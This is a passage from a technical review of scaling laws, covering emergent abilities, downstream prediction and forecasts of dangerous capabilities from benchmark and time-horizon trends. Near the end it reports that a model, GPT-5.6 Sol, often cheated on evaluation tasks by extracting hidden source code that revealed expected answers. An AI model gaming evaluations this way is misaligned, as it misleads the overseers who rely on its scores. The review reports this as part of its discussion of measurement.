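A formula with this many constants can fit almost any smooth curve, so only its predictions are informative. Caballero and colleagues compared it with four simpler formulas on public benchmarks, and it predicted best on 69 percent of the image tests and 75 percent of the language tests. Most of these tests measured error rates on tasks, not training loss. They recommend choosing the number of breaks by holding out the largest available runs and seeing which number predicts them best.

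Whether anyone can foresee a break depends mainly on f. The next table shows how much a single break lowers the excess loss compared with an unbroken curve. The exponent increases by 0.3 in both cases.

| Scale, relative to the break | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 2.8% | 0.00006% |
| Half | 11% | 0.2% |
| At the break | 19% | 4% |
| Ten times | 51% | 50% |

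The curves with gradual and sharp breaks are almost the same at ten times the scale of the break. At a tenth of the break's scale, the gradual break has already lowered the excess loss by nearly 3 percent, which careful measurements could detect. The sharp break has changed it by less than one part in a million, so a law with a sharp break and a law with no break would fit the pilot runs equally well, even though they predict very different losses at larger scales.

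Caballero and colleagues found this limit in small transformers learning to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. Each data point averaged more than 1,000 runs, but they could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720 examples. They then replaced the measurements with noise-free values computed from the fitted formula and still needed points up to about 415, so more runs at small scales would not have helped. Points far below a sharp break are often useless for predicting the curve above it.

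### The unified law and an outside test

The broken law has a single input. Caballero and colleagues extended it in 2026 to several inputs that vary together, such as parameters, distinct data, training steps and the learning rate. Like the Chinchilla formula, their Unified Neural Scaling Law has a floor and a separate term for each resource that can limit the model's performance. It adds a term that depends on several resources jointly, allows breaks in every term and sets an upper limit on the error. Further terms grow when a model overfits repeated data or the learning rate is too high, so the predicted loss can rise as well as fall.

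| Test of extrapolation | Rival formula | Rival's error | Unified law's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla training runs | Chinchilla formula | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Transformers with a constant learning rate | Chinchilla formula | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Recurrent networks with a constant learning rate | Chinchilla formula | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Language models trained on repeated data | Muennighoff and colleagues' formula | 6.2% | 0.8% |

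These are large improvements. On the Chinchilla runs, most of the gain came from the joint term and the breaks, since a version with only those additions had an error of 0.44 percent. Across all the tests, including those of task accuracy, the unified law predicted best in 89 percent of language cases and 61 percent of image cases.

It has the same limitation as the broken law. Caballero and colleagues tested the broken law on a puzzle in which a network must discover which 4 of 40 bits matter and whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. The law could predict the later improvement only when some of the fitted points lay close enough to each break.

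Zholus and colleagues, none of whom wrote either paper, compared both laws with simpler curves. They fitted each law and curve to robot models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then predicted the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. The table shows how far off each prediction was, in thousandths. The larger models' actual errors were around 0.2.

| Curve | Real robot | Simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
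| Power law with a floor | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Power law with a floor and a changing exponent | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken law, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified law, one break | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The broken law did better than the plain power law in both settings. The unified law did so only for the real robot and was the worst of the four in simulation, which suggests that its advantage does not extend to every kind of data. However, this comparison used compute as the only input, and the unified law was designed for several.

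The best curve was

L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

The formula's local exponent changes steadily with the logarithm of compute. For the real robot, the fitted constants imply that the excess loss falls with an exponent of about 0.2 at 10^20 FLOPs and 0.4 at 10^22. They also imply that below about 10^18 FLOPs, more compute would make the model worse, but the formula isn't reliable that far outside the range of the fit. It also doesn't explain the steepening. Zholus and colleagues chose the formula because it did best on the two held-out model sizes, so its small errors partly reflect that choice, and a larger model would be a fairer test.

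### Changes of method

A new training method usually requires fitting a new curve. Chen and colleagues at Meta added various features to recommendation models and found that a power law fitted each modified model well, but with different constants. In one case, adding film genres to the training prompts made recommendations worse at small scale and better at full scale, so a single small experiment would have led the developers to reject a useful change.

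Changing the training method can also move the floor. Zholus and colleagues first trained their models to predict two steps ahead from their own predictions. They later extended this to ten steps and added higher-resolution images in the final phase of training. The new recipe was more efficient above about 10^21 FLOPs, and its fitted floor was lower. The original floor therefore reflected a limit of the recipe, not of how predictable the robot's surroundings are. The same could be true of a floor fitted to language models.

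### Reinforcement learning

The largest recent change of method for language models is the growth of reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers track the pass rate on held-out problems instead of the loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how it grows. They fitted

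R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate and R_max is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. Well past C_mid, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B), which is again a power law in the distance from a limit, but with a much larger exponent than in ordinary training. Khatri and colleagues estimated B at about 2 for their best recipe, ScaleRL, so doubling the compute cuts a small remaining gap to about a quarter.

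A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000. These forecasts cover two- to threefold increases in compute, compared with more than 100-fold for the best forecasts of loss. When B, which sets the curve's steepness, is 2, a model trained with three times C_mid, the compute at which it has made half its total gain, has made 90 percent of that gain. At six times C_mid it has made 97 percent, so a forecast over that doubling covers only 7 percent of the gain and is unlikely to be far off.

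The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Calculating the last layer's outputs with more precise numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, far more than the 0.02 margin of error. Larger batches, longer answers and larger models also raised it. Some of these choices look worse at first. Larger batches, for example, did worse than small ones early in training but ended higher. Other choices, such as how to normalize the rewards, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

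Several other teams use a simpler law in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that both laws fit the training data almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. The simpler law must eventually fail, because no pass rate can exceed 100 percent, but a test over one doubling would barely show this. If the true curve is the S-shaped one with B equal to 1, the points at half of C_mid, C_mid and twice C_mid lie exactly on a straight line. One doubling beyond these points, the line gives 83 percent of the total possible gain and the true curve gives 80 percent. Three doublings beyond them, the line gives 117 percent and the true curve gives 94 percent.

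### Which breaks theory predicted in advance

An explanation of scaling laws should give the range over which they hold. Theorists have correctly predicted that some breaks must occur, but not where. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their straight lines had to flatten, but estimates of the lowest achievable loss still vary. A pass rate must also level off, but Khatri and colleagues had to train models to find out at what level.

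The data-based theories and Liu and Gore's mechanisms imply more specific limits, which remain untested in large language models. The broken and unified laws do not test these limits, because their users find the location of a break by fitting it to data.

The crossover between data sources is the closest thing to an advance prediction. A developer who has measured each source's loss curve separately can calculate where the slower one will start to dominate. In the example of code and web pages, the contributions become equal when (D / 1 billion)^0.2 = 3, or at 243 billion tokens, and the developer can work this out before training any model on more than a few billion. The calculation assumes that learning from one source doesn't help with the other, which is rarely quite true, and Zhao and Ren add a term for such transfer. Their tests used existing training runs. A stronger test would be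 to publish the location of a bend and then train a model past it.

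## From predicted loss to predicted abilities

Loss is an average over many tokens, and a particular ability may depend on very few of them. Scores on the tasks people care about, which researchers call downstream performance, can therefore jump, stall or fall while loss declines smoothly. If the theory of discrete skills is right, the smooth loss curve is an average of many abrupt gains.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

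Alongside its forecast of GPT-4's final loss, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a forecast of a coding score. The score came from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests for each answer. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass those tests. OpenAI fitted a power law to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α / C^k

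The left-hand side is zero when every attempt succeeds. Suppose it starts at 3.2 and halves with each tenfold increase in compute. After three such increases, the typical pass rate (the geometric mean over problems) has risen from 4 percent to 20, then 45, then 67 percent.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

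The method only works for problems that small models sometimes solve. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts will almost always include no successes, which leaves no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every pilot model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

In another task, Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and its outcome and must judge whether taking the bet was a good decision. The right answer depends on the odds, not on whether the person won. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models had followed that pattern, but GPT-4 reversed it, so a forecast that extended the trend would have predicted a lower score than before.

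### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a typical graph, scores stay near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rise sharply. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) counts 137 such abilities in Wei and colleagues' list.

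One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs of training compute. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 FLOPs, five times as much. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that the threshold for an ability is not fixed. Better training data, for example, may lower it.

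A flat performance curve can be misleading, as a test called Word in Context shows. The model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Google later used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 had required to train PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with the same basic design, and PaLM scored well above chance.

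Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring method was responsible. On six of their emergent tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. They pointed out, however, that they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise.

### How a metric can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring method usually creates the sudden jumps in measured ability. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an entire answer of n tokens right with probability p^n. When n is large, a steady improvement in p can therefore look like a sudden jump in accuracy on whole answers.

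| Chance that each token is right | Expected errors in 50 tokens | 5-token answer fully right | 50-token answer fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 77% | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 1.5 | 86% | 21.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 95% | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 99.5% | 95.1% |

As p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the model goes from almost never getting the long answer exactly right to doing so more often than not, while the expected number of errors falls steadily from 5 to 0.5. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a 0.5 percent success rate has about a 60 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

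Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance on exact answers.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of the claimed cases relied on one of two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

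The argument supports two-step forecasts like the Delphi team's, but converting a smooth quantity into a score magnifies any error in it. Under the same assumption of independent tokens,

chance of a perfect answer = e^(−n × l)

where l is the average loss on the answer's tokens. If the true value of l is 0.01 nats higher than forecast, success on a 50-token answer is 37 percent instead of 60 percent. On a 500-token answer, the same error lowers the success rate by a factor of about 150. Even an error of 0.004 nats, about the size of the error in Delphi's loss forecast, would change success on 500 tokens sevenfold. Forecasters also rarely have a curve for the loss on these particular tokens, as opposed to text in general.

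Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that checks its work can correct some of them. The formula can therefore indicate how sensitive a forecast is, but it can't reliably calculate a score.

### Where the metric argument stops

A harsh metric is often the right one. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a sum that comes out as 3,481 instead of 8,481 has three of its four digits right but is off by 5,000. To someone who needs the whole answer, a rise in accuracy from 0.5 to 60 percent is a real and sudden change, even if the model improved gradually. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute also depends on what a metric means for mastery of the task, not just on its mathematical form.

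Smoother metrics do not always remove the jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese. Scores began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether the metric was accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the correct option. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found a threshold with a probability-based metric on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

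Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities that a model assigns to the wrong options. Suppose that a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.30 to 0.40 but raises that of one wrong option from 0.25 to 0.45. The loss on the correct answer falls, yet the model now chooses the wrong option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability assigned to wrong options as the reason that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A forecaster would need to extrapolate the probabilities of the wrong options too.

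Chance differences between training runs can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), models that differed only in their random seed often fell into two groups, one that had learned a task and one that had not. Scale gradually changed the share of runs in each group.

Suppose that a successful run scores 90 percent and an unsuccessful one 20 percent. If the share of successful runs rises from 10 to 60 percent, the average score rises from 27 to 62 percent, although each run still scores either 90 or 20 percent. Zhao and colleagues found such splits even with continuous loss metrics. A developer who can afford only one large run would therefore need to forecast the probability of success, which a curve through one run at each size cannot provide.

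### Weak and strong scaling hypotheses

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims that people often make together. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss on held-out data falls as a power of compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that evidence could refute the weak hypothesis but not the strong one.

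Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the weak hypothesis could be proved wrong, because a loss curve could flatten or take some other shape. The strong hypothesis doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what scale, so if a larger model shows no new ability, a supporter can always say that the next one will. If someone predicts an ability accurately, it no longer counts as one of the unpredictable abilities that the strong hypothesis is about. They consider the weak hypothesis uninteresting on its own, because people care about loss mainly as a sign of ability.

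The contrast is less sharp than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest. A power law with an adjustable floor can also fit a flattening curve, so a flat stretch refutes the law only if its constants were fixed in advance, as they were for Delphi's registered loss forecast. The strong hypothesis also becomes testable once a researcher names an ability, a test and a scale. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend registering such predictions beforehand, with several metrics, so they object to the vague version of the claim, not to every claim about new abilities.

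They also doubt that existing tests measure cognitive abilities in models. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is evidence that the tests measure something in common. Nobody has a comparable account of a language model's abilities, so a test designed for people may measure something else in a model, even if researchers can forecast its scores perfectly.

### Predicting emergence by fine-tuning

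Snell and colleagues asked whether models that still score at chance contain enough information to predict when larger ones will succeed. They described scores from ordinary prompting with a flat line that starts to rise at a threshold:

score = chance level + slope × max(T − L, 0)

L is a model's pretraining loss and T is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They then fine-tuned models on the task, meaning that they trained them further on examples of it. Fine-tuned models started to succeed at a higher loss, and therefore at a smaller scale. With more examples, the threshold moved further. The team fitted

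T(n) = k × (ln n)^a + c

where n is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and c are fitted constants. Setting n to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gave the predicted threshold without fine-tuning.

They tested the method on saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from the open OpenLLaMA family. These copies scored at or close to chance on four tasks. They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predicted thresholds were well within 0.1 nats of the true ones. The team then removed the most capable of the small models from the fit, to see how early the method would have worked.

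| Task | What the model must do | Furthest successful prediction, in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | Judge whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer everyday questions | 1.9 times ahead |

These results count against the idea that emergence is unpredictable in principle. However, the forecasts had only a short lead in compute, and the standard of success was loose, allowing errors of up to 0.1 nats. The Chinchilla formula implies that reducing loss by 0.1 nats takes at least five times the compute at around 10^22 FLOPs, roughly the scale of these models, so a forecast could miss by more than its lead and still count as successful. The errors were well below that limit, though, when the fit included all the small models. One of the earlier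 forecasts for GSM8K failed, although the ones just before and after it succeeded.

The method gave useful results when the training data changed. Using 3-billion-parameter models from the second version of OpenLLaMA, which was trained on different text, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that this version would pass the MMLU threshold at a higher loss than the first on a common validation set. A developer could use such a test to compare datasets before paying for a large run.

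The researchers also tried a harder task, the APPS programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of them. The researchers predicted that if Meta had trained larger models on the same data, scores would have started to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No larger Llama 2 model existed, so they could not check this.

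Snell and colleagues note that their fourfold lead is much smaller than the thousandfold lead in OpenAI's coding forecast, where small models already had some success. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up learning that more pretraining would also have produced, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. They suspect the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

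### Predicting one score from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training new models by using public ones. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Three combinations of these scores accounted for about 97 percent of the variation among models, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent. Their law has two steps:

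capability = θ × log C + ν

score on a new task = S-shaped function of a weighted sum of capabilities

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The weights in the second step are the same for every family, so models from all families can contribute to one curve.

With dozens of models on that curve, some apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth slopes. The team fitted the law to models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted how stronger models would score on subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list. Predictions from capabilities were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. The team registered the fitted curves in May 2024, and the curves stayed accurate for models released over the next four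 months, including Llama 3.1 405B.

The same method, fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent. This prediction depended heavily on programming ability. The method also predicted how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning before answering.

Ruan and colleagues predicted each new model's score on a harder task from its measured scores on ordinary benchmarks, not from compute before the model was trained. This is useful when the harder task is expensive to run. Forecasting an untrained model's score also requires predicting its benchmark scores from smaller models in the same family, and any error there carries over into the final prediction. A new family has no smaller models from which to estimate θ and ν.

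Models with more compute tend to improve on almost every test, so the scores would be correlated even if the tests measured unrelated abilities. The importance of one general factor therefore does not answer Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's doubts about whether tests measure anything in common.

### How often downstream fits hold

Successful examples don't show how often such fits work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 tasks (39 percent) showed a smooth relation, meaning that the score changed linearly with some simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, rose abruptly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

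Researchers measure loss on validation text, and their choice of text could reverse a comparison between training datasets. In one example, they tested how well models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two large collections of mostly web text, answered questions in conversation. The RedPajama models did better when compared at equal loss on C4, but the C4 models did better at equal loss on computer code.

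Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, perhaps partly because the studies used different numbers of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, followed a trend only in the study whose models covered a wider range of losses.

The 39 percent figure describes one set of tasks and models and is not a general success rate. Some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for the models in the study. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes, more optimistically, that a simple law can predict benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. The two results are compatible if forecasters first check that the task they care about follows a trend in their training setup.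 That check requires models that already score above chance, so it is hardest to do for abilities that small models lack.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Many researchers predict scores from loss instead of compute, because models with the same loss often have similar abilities even if they differ in size. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested how far this holds with more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They changed one feature of training at a time and checked whether the models still fell on the same curve relating validation loss to loss on test questions.

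Changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings made little or no difference to the curve. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a state-space model, barely moved it. Changing the training text moved it substantially, and removing duplicates from a dataset moved it slightly. But the measure of ability was the loss on correct answers, not accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Mamba followed the curve closely even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

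*Small-Scale Experiments* turns this into a rule for research that loss captures ability as long as the training data stay fixed. Its authors include Lourie and Cho, who also found downstream fits unreliable. The two positions are consistent, because a developer who compares two architectures on the same data can choose the one with the lower loss without knowing which abilities it will have. The paper also checked the rule on accuracy, but only in small models and on tasks easy enough for them.

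Some changes to the training data may not affect the relation between loss and downstream performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several strategies for expanding a dataset and found that the resulting models all fell on one curve of downstream performance against validation loss. The paper's accuracy results are averages over five tasks, which can hide differences on individual tasks.

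The rule also has exceptions when the training data are the same. *Nexus* (2026) reports an optimizer that reaches nearly the same pretraining loss as a standard one but gives better downstream results, in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Equal loss is therefore good evidence, but not a guarantee, that models trained on the same text in ordinary ways have similar abilities.

### Models shaped by later training

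Most models that people use are trained further after pretraining. Developers fine-tune them on instructions and conversations, and then often apply reinforcement learning. This changes the training data, so two models with the same pretraining loss can end up with very different abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such training can change scores substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same.

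Pretraining loss can be a poor guide to which model will benefit most from later training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps the parameters small. The version with the lowest loss, 2.61, used a weight decay of 0.1. Raising the weight decay to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.71, a difference about twice the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. After fine-tuning on reasoning problems, the version with the higher loss did noticeably better.

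*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) found a similar problem in models of electrical brain recordings. As one model continued pretraining, its loss fell from 6.21 to 6.08, but its average score after fine-tuning dropped from 59.1 to 57.1 percent. A developer who chose the version with the lowest loss would have missed a better one, though models of brain recordings may not be a good guide to language models.

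Later training also complicates forecasts based on other scores. *Prescriptive Scaling* cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that training on the test tasks can make performance look more predictable. If newer models have had more of this training than older ones, a curve fitted to both mixes its effect with that of scale.

Recent models also vary more than a single general ability would suggest. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared coding and science scores for 34 models from ten developers and found a correlation of 0.72. A model's coding score predicted its science score only to within about 16 percentage points. Allowing GPT-5.4 more computation per answer moved its science score by 7.8 points relative to this trend, without changing its parameters. Developers reported most of these scores themselves, often under different conditions, so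 some of the scatter may come from the measurements.

A developer could respond by treating the whole process as the recipe, giving every pilot model the same later training and the same computation per answer, and then extrapolating the final score. Khatri and colleagues' short-range forecasts for reinforcement learning are a step in this direction.

But a pilot model may be too small to benefit from the later training. Wei and colleagues describe a case in which fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. A developer who had tested this fine-tuning only on small models would have wrongly predicted that it would harm the large one. Another team soon got the same technique to work in smaller models of a different design.

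## Forecasting dangerous capabilities

Safety researchers worry most about AI systems that could attack computer networks, act on their own in ways humans cannot easily stop, or help people make biological or chemical weapons. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, expect these capabilities to come from the same scaling that makes models better at ordinary work. For example, a model that writes better code might also write code to copy itself to other machines.

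### The links between compute and harm

Predicting harm from compute would take four steps, and a scaling law covers only the first one well.

| Link | Does a law cover it? |
|---|---|
| Compute to loss | Yes. Fitted curves have predicted loss over 100- to 300-fold increases in compute. |
| Loss to test scores | For some tasks. In one set of 46, only 18 followed a smooth trend. |
| Test scores to performance with tools and further training | Barely. Curves for reinforcement learning have held over two- to threefold increases in compute, and there is no established law for tools. |
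| Performance to effects in real hands | No. There are only a few experiments with people, most of them small. |

Most forecasters therefore skip the chain and instead extrapolate capability directly over time, estimate the rate of rare behaviour from small samples, or try to predict how much a model helps people from its benchmark scores.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, because models soon score close to 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, so that a trend can continue after any one test wears out. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models with the formula

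score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Each model gets one capability number, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If a dangerous capability requires a model 1.1 units above today's best, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it would arrive in 2.0 years at that rate. The uncertainty in the rate alone gives a range of 1.6 to 2.4 years.

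The true uncertainty is larger, because the slope can change. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one change in slope, the best fit placed the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. They also found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, probably because developers then began to train models to reason at length before answering.

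The pace may have changed again since. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomy, spent several months studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

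| Assumed trend | Units per year | Years to gain 1.1 units |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| Whole period | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| After April 2024 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| Twice the rate after April 2024 | 1.38 | 0.8 |

The evidence for the last row comes from one company, and outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, the choice of trend clearly affects the forecast more than the statistical error around any single trend does.

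Ho and colleagues tested in simulations whether their scale could reveal such an acceleration early. With moderate noise, it detected within two to three months that the pace had doubled. But it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations in which the pace had not changed, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

The figure of 1.1 units is also a guess, because nobody has established what score on a general scale corresponds to useful help with a weapon. At the average pace, an error of 0.3 units would move the date by more than six months.

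### Time horizons

METR measures capability as a length of time, which is easier to interpret. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model should complete half the time. METR gives each model a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time humans need, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

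The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. On any particular task of that length, the model's chance of success can be well above or below even. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

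In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Five more doublings would give a horizon of about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. The forecast date for reaching that horizon depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes in the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time | Five doublings take | Date reached |
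|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.7 years | Mid-2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 years | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 years | February 2027 |

The choice of tasks also affects the result. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which shortened the doubling time.

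Even forecasters who follow this trend closely have underestimated progress. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her forecast in case progress had sped up. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative.

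That interval is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so METR had to estimate how long the others would take people. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A month later, the problem became severe with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) got a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or 1.6 years of progress at the pace since 2023. METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model could not fully automate AI research.

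The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the pace since 2023, that would move the forecast date for a threshold stated in hours by about five months.

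A steady doubling time also does not imply steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed much of this easier range as the horizon rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o to 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain part of the fast doubling since 2024.

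*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader set of measurements that METR released in November 2026. The set adds much longer tasks and some whose results people have to judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

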